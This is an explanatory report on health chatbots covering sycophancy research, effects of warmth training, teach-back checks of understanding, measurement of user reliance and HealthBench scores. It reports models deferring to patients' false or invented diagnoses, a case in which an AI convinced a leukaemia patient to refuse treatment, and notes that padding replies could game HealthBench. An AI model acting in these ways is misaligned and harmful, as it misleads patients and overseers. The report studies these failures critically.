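*The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested whether nine models would change their diagnoses when a patient disagreed. The researchers gave them 1,391 cases from medical exams and case reports, rewritten in the first person. Each model ranked its five most likely diagnoses, and a simulated patient then insisted three times on a different one. The patient added no symptoms or test results, so new evidence could not explain a change in diagnosis.

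The models adopted the patient's false belief in 23.2% of conversations and switched to a third diagnosis in a further 19.5%. The newest models tested, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, both free to use, did better than most, but they still often changed their diagnosis when the patient disagreed without giving a reason.

| | Average of nine models | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
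| Adopted a plausible false diagnosis | 32.1% | 10.7% | 15.7% |
| Changed diagnosis after neutral questions | 16% | 8% | 20% |
| Changed diagnosis after bare disagreement | 65% | 48% | 63% |

Some patients insisted on a diagnosis that the researchers had made up. Claude Sonnet 5 never accepted one and GPT-5.6 Luna did in 2.8% of conversations, but the older Gemma-3-27B did in half. In one example, Gemma correctly suggested silicosis, a lung disease caused by dust, for a man who had worked in glass manufacturing for 20 years. The patient said that silicosis would destroy his life and asked whether he could have "Vorliera syndrome" instead. Gemma immediately moved the invented disease to the top of its list of possible diagnoses.

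Asking "are you sure?" can change a model's diagnosis even though the question offers no alternative and no evidence, possibly because it gives the model nothing to examine except its own answer. Ping and colleagues found support for this in the reasoning that models wrote before replying. Models that looked back at their earlier answer were more likely to abandon it, but when users cited a made-up source, models scrutinized the source instead. Models changed their answer less often when users cited several fake sources (5.67%) than when users cited none (8.69%).

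Training may also contribute. In Shapira's test, reward models favoured agreement slightly more often when the user challenged an answer with "Are you sure?" than when the user tentatively suggested a wrong one. The design of Manoranjan's study could exaggerate the effect, because the models had to produce a new ranking after every message, and swapping two close candidates counted as a change. But the design can't explain the whole effect, because Claude Sonnet 5 dropped 42% of the diagnoses it had given its highest confidence rating when the patient merely disagreed, compared with 6.6% when the patient asked neutral questions.

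Patients are sometimes right, so an assistant that never changed its answer would be dangerous too. When the simulated patient named the correct diagnosis in an exam case, the share of conversations in which a model moved from a wrong answer to the right one ranged from 6.7% (Claude Sonnet 5) to 51.9% (Llama-3.1-8B). Llama's higher figure isn't a sign of better judgement, because it started with far more wrong answers to correct and adopted true beliefs only 4.9 percentage points more often than plausible false ones. Most of the other models distinguished true beliefs from false ones more clearly.

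Pushing could do harm even when patient and model agreed. Every model abandoned a correct initial diagnosis at least 23% of the time when the patient named the same one. Manoranjan and colleagues suspect this happened because some of the scripted patients argued against whatever the model said.

These simulated patients described their illnesses in clinical terms, and the researchers turned off the models' extended reasoning. Real users would be vaguer, which would give a model more reason to doubt its answer and perhaps make it easier to persuade.

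### Warmth, sadness and accuracy

People who are ill are often distressed when they write to an assistant, and developers want it to respond kindly. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Nature, 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested how warmth affects accuracy. They had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in real chatbot conversations to sound warmer while keeping the content the same, and trained five models on the results. They compared each warm model with its original on medical questions, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

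| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 percentage points |
| The question and sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and admiration for or deference to the model | 5.2 |
| The question and a false belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a false belief and emotion | 12.1 |

The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task, so these are large increases. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, but most of the average increases in its results are smaller. On medical questions, the increase was 8.6 points.

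Warmth seems to cause the added errors, rather than the extra training itself. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, the models made about as many errors as before or fewer. Instructing a model to be warm had a weaker and less consistent effect than training it to be. The warm models did about as well as the originals on most standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests would probably miss the problem.

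The Oxford Internet Institute's (2026) summary of the research includes an example similar to the chest-pain case. Most models answer that coughing to stop a heart attack is a hoax, but a warmer model treated the idea as interesting.

All five models, including GPT-4o, are now old, and companies may have found better ways to make a model friendly. The result for sadness is still a concern because users who say they are sad may be the ones with nobody else to check the answer. A cold assistant would be a poor remedy, and Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training models on examples of "warm but honest" disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists. Nobody yet knows how well that would preserve both warmth and honesty.

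### Whether users trust an assistant that agrees with them

The evidence is mixed on whether users trust sycophantic systems. *From Preference Data to Personalization* cites Cheng and colleagues, who show that users can prefer and trust sycophantic advice about their relationships. But Shapira and colleagues cite several studies for the view that systems which rarely challenge a mistake feel less trustworthy. Both could be true, because people may dislike flattery when they recognise it but can't easily recognise it when they share the mistake.

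Warning users doesn't seem to solve this. Manoranjan and colleagues report an experiment in which warning labels changed how people saw a sycophantic AI but not how much it influenced them.

In one reported case from 2025, an AI convinced Joe Riley, an elderly man with leukaemia, that he had a rare complication and that his oncologist's treatment would make him worse. His son asked two doctors who had written a study the AI cited, and they contradicted the AI. Riley still refused treatment and relented only when it was too late to save him. One case can't show how often this happens, but once a person trusts an AI that agrees with them, even the experts it cites may not change their mind.

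### What to do when the user pushes back

As with hedges, new facts should change an assistant's advice and objections alone shouldn't. A reasonable procedure is:

1. Ask whether there is a new fact, such as a symptom, a test result or a medicine the user hasn't mentioned.
2. If there is, reconsider the advice and say how the fact affects it.
3. If there isn't, keep the advice and state it as firmly as before.
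4. Acknowledge the worry or the cost behind the objection.
5. Offer a step the user can accept.

The assistant should also reread what the user has already said to check its own advice for mistakes. If it finds one, it should say so and correct the advice. It should change its advice only if it can name the fact or error behind the change, so "You know your body best" is not enough.

Objections that sound like mere pressure can conceal a useful fact:

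| The user says | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|
| "I've had this before and it was fine." | Ask what it turned out to be and whether anyone did tests. |
| "My sister thinks I'm overreacting." | Keep the advice, unless she has noticed something the user hasn't. |
| "I read that you can treat this at home." | Ask what the article says, and check whether it applies. |
| "Another AI said it's nothing." | Ask what the user told it, in case the two had different information. |
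| "Are you sure?" | Check the reasoning again, and say what the advice rests on. |

The last step of the procedure is the easiest to get wrong. It should make the advice easier to follow without weakening it. In an emergency, the only step to offer is help getting emergency care.

Nobody seems to have tested this procedure with real users. It follows from what went wrong in the experiments, which doesn't guarantee that a model would carry it out well.

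### A person who wants chest pain to be indigestion

The 58-year-old woman writes that her chest has felt tight for 40 minutes since dinner and that she is sweating. She adds, "It's just indigestion, isn't it? Please say it is." Her symptoms are far beyond the point at which emergency care is worth its cost, so the assistant should begin with that:

> Call an ambulance now. This could be indigestion, but a heart attack can feel the same, and I can't tell which it is. You need a heart tracing and blood tests to find out. Don't drive yourself.

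"This could be indigestion" is true, and denying it would give the user a good reason to distrust the rest of the reply. A judge as strict as the one in MedPRESS might object to the statement, but the reply is safe because the possibility of indigestion doesn't change the advice.

Suppose she says she had the same feeling last year and it was only indigestion. The assistant should repeat the advice before asking about that: "Please call now. While you wait, tell me whether anyone tested your heart last year." Even a normal result from last year wouldn't show what is happening tonight.

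She then says that an antacid has helped a little. This is a new fact and deserves an answer, but it doesn't change the advice, because pain from the heart can also ease for a while after an antacid. The assistant should tell her so. Finally she admits that she is frightened and doesn't want to make a fuss over nothing. The assistant could write:

> It's frightening, and I understand that you don't want a fuss. Ambulance crews often see chest pain that turns out to be harmless. I still think you should call, because nothing you've told me rules out a heart attack. Put the phone on speaker and say, "I'm 58, my chest has been tight for 40 minutes and I'm sweating." Then unlock the front door and sit down.

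This acknowledges her fear and gives her words to say without changing the advice. A sycophantic reply might be "It does sound like indigestion. Try another antacid and call if it gets worse." That includes a warning but also gives her permission to wait. MedPRESS often found this kind of answer.

If the hospital tests her heart and finds nothing wrong, she may write again the next day to ask whether she can stop worrying. The assistant now has evidence to support reassuring her, and can say: "Your tests make it very unlikely that last night's pain was a heart attack. Follow the plan the hospital gave you. If the tightness comes back, call an ambulance again, because yesterday's tests can't rule out a new problem."

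### People whom doctors have dismissed before

A serious objection to this procedure is that firmness may drive away people whom doctors have already dismissed. Someone who has spent years being told that their symptoms are stress may hear "I'm keeping my advice" as another dismissal and leave for a chatbot that agrees. They may also be right about their illness. Manoranjan's team cites research on the long delays people with rare diseases face before diagnosis.

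The same study included a simulated patient of this kind, exhausted after seeing many doctors and convinced of a particular diagnosis. The models adopted this patient's false belief in 43.0% of conversations, compared with 12.6% to 21.9% for the other patients who proposed a diagnosis. Even Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 9.3%. People with such a history may therefore be the most likely to get a false diagnosis from an assistant that tries to sound supportive. The study can't show whether firmness would drive such people away, because a simulated patient can't leave.

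Part of the answer is to be firm about what the person should do and open about what is wrong with them. Their history can contain facts that the simulated patient wasn't allowed to add, such as how long they have been ill, which tests they have had and which treatments failed. The assistant should ask for these before it disagrees, since a common diagnosis becomes less likely if its usual treatment has already failed. It can then say:

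> Several doctors have sent you home without an explanation, and they may have missed something. I can't confirm that you have this disease, because what you've described also fits more common ones. A test could help settle it. I can help you write a one-page summary with your symptoms, dates and past results, and a question for the doctor: "What would rule this out?"

This takes the illness seriously without endorsing the diagnosis, and it gives the person something to use at the next appointment. Some people will still leave, but an assistant that kept them by confirming a disease they don't have could prevent them from getting the treatment they need, as happened to Joe Riley.

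The woman with chest pain could be more open to firm advice if she has been dismissed before. If a hospital once sent her home and told her she was anxious, she may be calling the pain indigestion to avoid being embarrassed again. The assistant can tell her that the earlier visit doesn't make tonight's pain less urgent, and suggest that she tell the ambulance crew, "Last time you said it was anxiety. Please check my heart."

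## Checking that the user has understood

An assistant tells a man with a sore knee to ask a pharmacist before he takes ibuprofen, and then asks whether that is clear. He says yes. The assistant learns very little from his answer, because people often say they have understood when they haven't.

### Feeling informed and being informed

Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues (2026), in *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms*, gave 334 American adults one of three consent forms for the same stroke-prevention trial, then tested them on it. Average scores ranged from 65.7% with the worst form to 79.3% with the best. But 93% felt well informed after reading the worst form, and 96% after reading the best. Asking readers whether they felt well informed would not have revealed that one form was much better.

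The gap between claimed and actual understanding can be especially wide for risks. In *Participants’ understanding of a randomized controlled trial (RCT) through informed consent procedures*, Shiono, Zheng and colleagues (2014) surveyed 376 Japanese women who had joined a trial of ultrasound screening for breast cancer. Of these women, 78.2% said they understood the trial's risks and discomforts, but only 14.1% correctly disagreed with a statement that these were no greater than in ordinary screening. The result probably exaggerates the problem, because about 43% of the women were in the group that got only an ordinary mammogram and could reasonably have answered that they faced no extra risk. Still, more than a third answered "unsure" to this question, although 92% said that staff had confirmed their understanding.

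*Assessment of the understanding of informed consent including participants' experiences* (Atal, Dunne and colleagues, 2018), a much smaller study, found that 15 pregnant women in a diabetes trial rated their own understanding at 92 out of 100 but scored 72 when tested. The two scales aren't strictly comparable. Lack of time is unlikely to explain the gap, since the consent meetings averaged 32 minutes.

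People's reports of their own understanding are somewhat informative. In *Understanding Informed Consent*, Tănase, Cosoroabă and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of 0.35 between self-rated and tested understanding among 275 Romanian adults who read an imaginary consent form, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A user who says "I'm lost" probably is, but "got it" is weak evidence that the user has understood.

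Researchers sometimes rely on self-ratings too. Shiely, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Trial participants’ self-reported understanding of randomisation phrases in participation information leaflets*, asked 73 people to rate 48 descriptions of random assignment. People said they understood comparisons to a lottery or a coin toss, though they disliked them. The researchers didn't test whether people had understood. The 25-year-old woman in Appelbaum's interview would presumably also have said she understood "like a lottery", yet she decided that her own study didn't use one.

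Even a test can miss this kind of mistake if it only requires people to repeat facts. In *Video consent is preferred over written informed consent in pediatric rheumatology research*, participants got about 90% of the factual questions right, but only about 35% correctly answered the one question that required an inference. That question may simply have been hard, but the result is still a reason to ask the man what he will do, since he might repeat the advice without being able to use it.

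### Simpler forms, videos and conversation

Researchers have been trying to improve consent since at least 1969, with mixed results. *Study needed on consent process* describes James Flory and Ezekiel Emanuel's 2004 review of 42 trials. *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process* (Nishimura, Carey and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 54 methods, all from randomised trials, and calculated average effects where possible.

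| Method | Trials with a clear gain, Flory and Emanuel | Methods with a clear gain, Nishimura and colleagues | Average effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler or redesigned forms | 6 of 15 | 9 of 22 | 1.73 |
| Video and computer presentations | 3 of 12 | 5 of 16 | 0.30 (could be chance) |
| Longer discussion | 3 of 5 | 3 of 6 | 0.53 or 1.03 |
| Tests with feedback | 5 of 5 | 1 of 3 | Not calculated |

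The 1.73 for simpler forms would be a very large effect, but the individual trials don't support it. Nishimura and colleagues list scores for 21 comparisons of forms, and the median gain was three percentage points. The average effect was much smaller when people were deciding about a real study (0.57, which could be due to chance) than when they were imagining one (2.23). For longer discussion, the review reports an effect of 0.53 in its abstract but 1.03 in its results.

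The perfect record that tests with feedback had in the earlier review is also doubtful. Flory and Emanuel pointed out that these trials taught and tested people with identical wording, so participants could have memorised the answers.

Emanuel said in 2004 that nobody had tested a well-designed short form, and his 2026 trial did so. The original form had 21 pages and nearly an 11th-grade reading level, which suits readers of about 16. The researchers simplified it into a 14-page form and a three-page form, both below a sixth-grade level. Readers of the 14-page form scored 79.3%. Readers of the three-page form scored 69.3%, which was not reliably better than the 65.7% for the original. Perhaps the three-page form left out too much of what the test covered. Its readers were also more likely to want more information about the study's procedures. The participants were healthy people imagining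 a decision, so the gain might be smaller in a real trial. In a smaller survey, Feinberg, Gajra and colleagues (*Simplifying informed consent as a universal precaution*, 2024) also found that people did better on a test after reading a simplified form.

This suggests that an assistant should simplify its wording before it cuts content. Emanuel and colleagues also cite evidence that people routinely ignore the full consent form when it comes with a short summary. If the assistant begins with a summary, that summary needs to include the danger signs.

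Video seems to help when it replaces text, but to add little when shown alongside text. According to *The effectiveness of visual-based interventions on health literacy in health care*, people understood health videos better than written information, by 0.65 of a standard deviation, but no better than a talk with a doctor. In *Audiovisual Augmentation of Electronic Consent to Improve Consent Rates and Comprehension*, a 2026 trial of 884 people, adding any of three videos to the text made no difference. Most of them had understood the text well, so there was little for the videos to improve.

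Trials of consent to surgery and other procedures give more support to methods that require the patient to respond. In trials between 2008 and 2018, 6 of 14 written aids improved patients' understanding, as did 15 of 27 videos and similar aids and 11 of 13 interactive programs. Understanding also improved with all three methods in which staff tested patients, or had them repeat information, and then filled the gaps. However, three is a small number, and the gain can be small. Among 575 American surgical patients, those whose doctors had them repeat key facts averaged 71.4% on a test, compared with 68.2% for the rest.

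A computer can hold a conversation of this kind. Nishimura and colleagues describe a 2009 experiment by Bickmore's team in which a computer character explained a consent form. In a comparison of 18 people, those who heard the computer's explanation scored 42% and those who heard a person's scored 39%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both explanations worked better than reading alone for people with adequate health literacy, but it is unclear whether anyone else benefited. A modern chatbot could adapt its explanation far more than that program, but it could also make things up.

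### Results for people who read with difficulty

By 2011, researchers had published only six studies of ways to improve consent for people with low literacy, and only one was randomised. Comprehension was highest in the two that used teach-back or something close to it, and lowest in the two that changed only the reading level.

In *Use of a modified informed consent process among vulnerable patients* (2006), staff read a simple consent form aloud to 204 people aged 50 or over, 40% of whom had limited literacy. They then asked seven questions, explained again whatever a person had got wrong, and repeated the process until every answer was right. In the first round, 28% of people answered all seven correctly, rising to 80% after the second round and 98% by the end. People with lower literacy needed more rounds.

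The study had no comparison group, and repeating the same questions can lead people to memorise the answers. But it suggests that a single explanation, even a simple one read aloud, is not enough for most people, and that most need only one correction. *Clinical Research in Low-Literacy Populations* similarly found that about 40% of people could explain all eight main points of a trial at the first attempt. Those with higher literacy did much better.

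*Health literacy predicts participant understanding of orally-presented informed consent information* reports that health literacy still matters when people listen rather than read. An assistant that reads its answers aloud therefore still needs to check that the user has understood.

### How teach-back works

Teach-back is the method that nurses and doctors use for this:

1. Explain one or two points in plain words.
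2. Ask the person to say in their own words what they will do. Make it clear that this is a check on the explanation.
3. Compare the answer with what the person needs to know.
4. If something is missing or wrong, explain that part again in a different way.
5. Ask again.

If the person has to do something with their hands, such as measuring a child's medicine in a syringe, they can demonstrate it instead, a method called show-back.

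The best evidence for teach-back concerns medicines. *Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare* (Şenol, Ozcelik and Avcı, 2026) reviewed nine randomised trials with 1,299 participants and found moderately strong evidence that programmes using teach-back helped parents give the right dose. These programmes often also included pictures, simpler leaflets or a standard syringe, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from teach-back. The paper also cites a review of trials in which teach-back had inconsistent effects on knowledge.

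Clinicians rarely check that patients have understood, and they overestimate how often they do. *Utilizing the "teach-back" method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* reports that trainee doctors believed they used teach-back, which means asking patients to explain the information in their own words, 60% of the time, but they actually used it 2.5% of the time. Training raised actual use to 53%. An AI assistant doesn't get tired or fall behind schedule, so it could check more consistently.

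The AI also has to judge the user's answers, and a model that tends to agree with people might accept "yeah, pharmacist, got it". Before it asks the question, it should decide what a right answer must include. For the man with the knee, the answer must include speaking to the pharmacist before he takes the first tablet.

### A short check in a chat

A chat leaves room for perhaps two questions, so one should be about the next action and the other about the danger sign. The assistant gives the advice first, in a form that also works when spoken:

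> Ask a pharmacist before you take any ibuprofen, because it can raise your blood pressure. Go to hospital the same day if your knee gets hot and swollen, or if you suddenly can't stand on it. I'd like to check that I explained that well. What will you do about a painkiller today?

The man says he'll take a couple of ibuprofen and mention it next time he's at the pharmacy. He remembers that he should talk to the pharmacist, but not that he should do it before taking the ibuprofen.

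> I should have made the order clearer. You'd need to talk to the pharmacist first, and only take ibuprofen if they say it's safe with your tablets. If you found some in a drawer tonight, what would you do?

He says he would leave it there until he had asked. The assistant can now move on to the danger sign.

> Yes, leave it there. One more question. What would make you go to hospital the same day?

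He says he would go if the pain got really bad. That is sensible, but he has missed the signs that the assistant mentioned.

> You're right to get help if the pain gets bad. But a hot, swollen knee needs a hospital even if it doesn't hurt much, because it could be infected. If you woke up tomorrow with a hot, puffy knee that only ached a little, what would you do?

He says he would go that day, and the assistant can stop there.

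Each second try at the check puts the user in a new situation, so they can't pass by repeating the assistant's words. This answers Flory and Emanuel's objection about memorising and tests whether the user can apply the advice.

Each message has short sentences, no lists or brackets, and a single question at the end, because a listener can't look back at it. If a spoken answer sounds wrong, the assistant should first repeat what it heard, in case it misheard. Research staff already use teach-back remotely. Under the protocol for *Engaging English- and Spanish-speaking older adults with and without possible cognitive impairment*, they read the consent form aloud by phone or video and then check people's understanding.

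### Making people think before they accept an answer

Teach-back checks whether a person has understood the advice, not whether the advice is correct. If the assistant had told the man that ibuprofen was safe with his tablets, the same questions might have reinforced the mistake.

Other prompts try to make people judge an answer before they accept it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of them. Participants had to make their own decision before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for the suggestion, or click to request it. These prompts reduced overreliance more than explanations of the AI's reasoning did. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

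An AI advising a man about ibuprofen does better to ask him something he can answer from his own knowledge than to make him decide for himself, since he came to it because he doesn't know. It could say, "Before you act on this, do you have any illness, or take any medicine, that I haven't asked you about?" The question makes him pause, and his answer could change the advice.

### When to check and when not to

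Checking is worthwhile when a misunderstanding could cause harm and the user will be acting alone. Examples include advice about doses, medicines to avoid, and waiting at home. If a user only wants to know what a kneecap does, checking would be irritating.

In an emergency, the assistant shouldn't delay help to check that the user has understood. The woman with chest pain needs to call an ambulance, and the assistant should ask only whether she is calling now.

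During a long chat, the advice may change several times, and the user may remember an earlier version. The assistant should restate the final plan and check that the user has understood it, instead of asking questions throughout.

Some people will feel tested, particularly those who did badly at school or hide their difficulty with reading. It should help if the assistant takes responsibility for the explanation, as it does in the example by saying "I should have made the order clearer". The user should also be free to skip the question.

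Researchers can turn away someone who still doesn't understand. In *The advance care planning PREPARE study among older Veterans*, patients who can't pass the check of understanding after three attempts can't join. An assistant can't sensibly withhold health advice for that reason, and a third question would probably annoy more people than it helped. If the second try fails, the assistant can offer a short note for the user to show to a pharmacist or a relative: "I take blood pressure tablets. Can I take ibuprofen?"

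Many users will leave without answering, so the assistant should give all its advice, including the action and the danger sign, before it asks anything, as it does in the example. It shouldn't treat silence as understanding. If the man comes back a week later, it can ask what the pharmacist told him.

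## Measuring whether the limits got across

Teach-back can show whether the man with the sore knee understood one piece of advice. But a developer, hospital or regulator judging an assistant needs to know whether its warnings, hedges and referrals improve what many users do. Users' answers about how much they trust the assistant can be misleading, though they are easy to collect.

### Why lower trust is not the goal

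A company could lower trust in its assistant by making the answers worse. A frightening warning could also lower trust, but a user might then ignore everything the assistant says, including advice to ask a pharmacist. Zhou's risk cards lowered trust, but they may not have improved anyone's judgement.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and argue that trust ratings don't show whether people rely on AI appropriately. One person may trust a system because it agrees with them, while another distrusts it but has to use it anyway. Four other outcomes are more useful:

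| Outcome | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | Share of right answers that users act on | Told to see a pharmacist before taking ibuprofen, he does |
| Wrong advice rejected | Share of wrong answers that users don't act on | Told that ibuprofen is safe with any tablets, he doesn't take it |
| Correct disposition | Share of users who choose the level of care that doctors chose | His knee turns hot and swollen, and he goes to hospital that day |
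| Knowledge of limits | Share of users who can name what the assistant didn't know or can't do | He says it didn't know about his tablets |

The first two outcomes don't cover everything. A user can reject a wrong answer and still do the wrong thing, as Steyvers's participants sometimes did. A man who always asks his pharmacist may do the right thing without learning anything about the assistant, and that habit won't help him with a question about chest pain.

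Measuring disposition requires cases on which doctors agree. For *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026), five emergency physicians rated the urgency of each of 667 cases. They disagreed so much on 217 that the researchers put those cases in a separate set.

### How a strong warning can make decisions worse

In this invented example, users read 200 answers, of which 140 are right and 60 are wrong. A good decision means following a right answer or rejecting a wrong one.

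| | Fixed disclaimer | Strong warning | Targeted warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed | 120 | 90 | 118 |
| Wrong answers followed | 45 | 25 | 25 |
| Underreliance (right answers rejected) | 20 of 140 (14%) | 50 of 140 (36%) | 22 of 140 (16%) |
| Overreliance (wrong answers followed) | 45 of 60 (75%) | 25 of 60 (42%) | 25 of 60 (42%) |
| Good decisions | 120 + 15 = 135 | 90 + 35 = 125 | 118 + 35 = 153 |

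The strong warning cut overreliance from 75% to 42%. It stopped users from following 20 wrong answers but also 30 right ones, so they made ten fewer good decisions overall. The targeted warnings also stopped users from following 20 wrong answers, but only two right ones. A tester who measured only overreliance would rate the two kinds of warning equally.

Counting good decisions treats both kinds of error as equally bad, but they may not be. If following a wrong answer does more than 1.5 times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the strong warning is better than the disclaimer. But rejecting good advice can also be fatal. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) gives the example of a doctor who rejects an AI's correct diagnosis. A tester should report the two errors separately and say how much weight each one gets.

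The result also depends on how often the assistant is right. If the rates at which users followed right and wrong answers stayed the same, the strong warning would lead to more good decisions than the disclaimer only when fewer than about 61% of answers were right. If 90% were right, good decisions would fall from about 159 with the disclaimer to 127 with the strong warning. Blanket warnings therefore do more harm as models improve.

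### What the user would have done anyway

A user who follows right advice may have planned to do the same thing before asking. To separate judgement from coincidence, 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had participants decide first, then see the AI's advice and decide again. Researchers can then calculate two more rates:

- When the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, how often did the person switch?
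- When the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, how often did the person stick with their own answer?

Deciding before seeing the advice makes people more careful, as in Buçinca's experiment, so a test built this way may make users look more cautious than they are at home. Adding a group that sees the advice straight away would show the size of this effect.

### Four chatbot voices tested on Indian health workers

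*Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain, 2026) reports an experiment in rural Rajasthan that measured both kinds of error. The August 2024 experiment tested 61 ASHAs, the community health workers who support mothers and newborns in Indian villages. They averaged about 15 years' experience, and none had used a chatbot based on a large language model.

The researchers mocked up four WhatsApp chatbots that gave the same information in different voices. One was neutral, one described what most ASHAs in the area do, one told stories about a fellow ASHA, and one cited health department guidelines.

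The researchers also wrote a right and a wrong version of each reply, based on the workers' official training. For example, if a family resists a hospital birth, the right advice was to keep counselling them and the wrong advice was to stop. Each worker read four exchanges, two on routine matters such as vaccination dates and two on ambiguous ones like the hospital birth. After each one, she said whether she would follow the advice. About half of the replies were wrong, which the researchers explained afterwards. In a separate task, the workers were shown the chatbots in pairs and chose which of the two they preferred.

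| Voice | Times preferred (of 61) | Routine: right advice followed | Routine: wrong advice followed | Ambiguous: right advice followed | Ambiguous: wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 22 | 81.8% | 55.6% | 85.7% | 53.3% |
| What most ASHAs do | 36 | 86.7% | 57.1% | 71.4% | 80.0% |
| A fellow ASHA's story | 53 | 75.0% | 90.0% | 93.8% | 100% |
| Health department | 11 | 90.5% | 9.1% | 88.9% | 7.1% |

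The workers liked the fellow ASHA chatbot best and followed nearly all of its wrong advice. They liked the health department chatbot least, but they rejected nearly all of its wrong advice and still followed about nine in ten of its right answers. A company choosing among these chatbots by user preference would have picked the most dangerous one.

Interviews suggest why. One worker said the official style made her slow down and compare the advice with what she knew, which is how she spotted the mistake. Another read that a child who misses the measles-rubella vaccine at nine months should not get it later. She had never heard this, but she assumed the rules had changed because the chatbot said a fellow ASHA had advised the same.

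In ambiguous cases, workers also relied on colleagues to know what was practical. A fellow ASHA knows which families will accept advice and which journeys are possible, so trusting her is usually sensible. The workers' mistake was to extend that trust to a chatbot that only imitated her. Some of the "wrong" advice may have been defensible, since a worker might have good reasons to stop pressing a hostile family.

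The percentages rest on very few answers. The published rates imply that the 9.1% is one wrong answer followed out of 11, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from nearly zero to about 40%. The paper also gives the same regression results for routine and ambiguous cases, although they fit only the routine ones. Still, across both kinds of case, workers followed 34 of 36 wrong answers from the fellow ASHA and 2 of 25 from the health department, a gap too large to dismiss as chance.

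The official voice seems to have helped these workers because it reminded them of their training. A patient without that training might simply obey it. A chatbot also shouldn't claim a health department's authority for advice the department never gave. The workers only said what they would do after reading a single reply, so the study can't show what they would do in the field or how they would react to an official voice after a month of use.

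Wadhwa and colleagues consider overreliance the worse error, because a worker who rejects correct advice can still rely on her training and her supervisor. Underreliance matters more for a patient who has nobody else to ask.

The researchers summarise their results as "calibrated trust", the share of right advice followed minus the share of wrong advice followed. In routine cases, this was 81 points for the health department and −15 for the fellow ASHA. The measure is useful but can mislead. In the invented example, the disclaimer scores 11 points and the strong warning 23, even though the strong warning led to fewer good decisions. The measure doesn't account for how many answers were right, so a tester should report that too.

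### A scale for misconceptions about the assistant

Users' knowledge of an AI's limits is harder to measure than their reliance on it, but research on clinical trials offers a model. According to Psychiatric News, researchers relied on interviews to detect the therapeutic misconception until 2012, when Appelbaum, Lidz and their collaborators published a ten-item scale. Participants rate how strongly they agree with statements about their own trial. The statements cover three mistaken beliefs: that the treatment is tailored to them, that they are more likely to benefit than they really are, and that the trial exists to help them.

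The researchers began with 28 statements and dropped those that didn't group well with the others. They then interviewed the same participants. People who showed a misconception in the interview scored higher on the scale, but the match was only modest. At the best cut-off, the scale flagged 72% of people who had a misconception and wrongly flagged 39% of those who didn't. The scale can therefore be used to compare groups, as in the slideshow trial by Christopher and colleagues, but not to establish that a particular person has misunderstood.

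The total score also combines different errors. Unlike Henderson and colleagues' definition, the scale counts exaggerated hopes of benefit, so the cancer patients Mark and Susan could get similar totals. A version for chatbots should report each kind of error separately.

Researchers have already adapted the scale for another setting. *Giving samples or “getting checked”* describes a questionnaire for Latino communities about donating biological samples to research, which people can mistake for having a medical check-up. Two of its three parts are based on the scale, and some of the wording in those parts comes from community interviews.

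No validated version for chatbot users seems to exist. A first draft might include these statements, with answers from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree":

| Belief to test | Statement | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| The answer was tailored to me | "The assistant knew which medicines I take." | Disagree, unless the user said or the assistant can see their records |
| A professional was involved | "A doctor, nurse or pharmacist checked this answer before I saw it." | Disagree |
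| Someone is looking after me | "Someone will contact me if I stop writing." | Disagree |
| I can spot a mistake | "If this answer were wrong, it would sound less sure." | Disagree |
| More facts could change the answer | "The advice might be different if I had told it more about my health." | Usually agree |

The statements are about the chat the person has just had, not AI in general. The last one is reverse-worded so that someone who agrees with everything doesn't get a consistent score. The correct responses depend on the product and the conversation, so the tester has to check each transcript.

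To validate the scale, researchers would need to interview users, as Appelbaum's team did, and include people who need the statements read aloud. They should also check whether people with more misconceptions follow more wrong advice. If they don't, the scale might still measure understanding, but lowering people's scores wouldn't make them safer.

### What HealthBench and similar tests measure

Most published scores for health assistants come from tests without users. The best known of these tests is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) describes it as 5,000 health conversations, developed with 262 physicians across 60 countries. The physicians wrote criteria for a good reply to each conversation, such as asking for a missing fact, expressing suitable uncertainty or sending the person to emergency care. Another language model grades the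 replies, adding or subtracting points for each criterion a reply meets.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), as corrected on 22 September, gives these scores out of 100:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 56.5 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench Hard (1,000 difficult conversations) | 31.5 | 33.1 | 36.6 |
| HealthBench Consensus (criteria most physicians agreed on) | 95.6 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
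| HealthBench Professional (clinicians' questions) | 51.8 | 60.5 | 64.7 |

A HealthBench score of 58.3 is a length-adjusted percentage of the available points, not the percentage of answers that were right. Longer replies have more chances to meet a criterion, so OpenAI subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Without this adjustment, a developer could raise the score by adding hedges and referrals that users would never read.

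The totals also don't show how well a model hedges, refers users to care or asks for context, so a buyer should request those results separately. An average can hide dangerous failures too. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* reports that the 2025 models' worst-case performance was a third lower. *GAPS* (2025), which proposes a rival test, objects that physicians set the weights by hand without explaining why some criteria count more than others.

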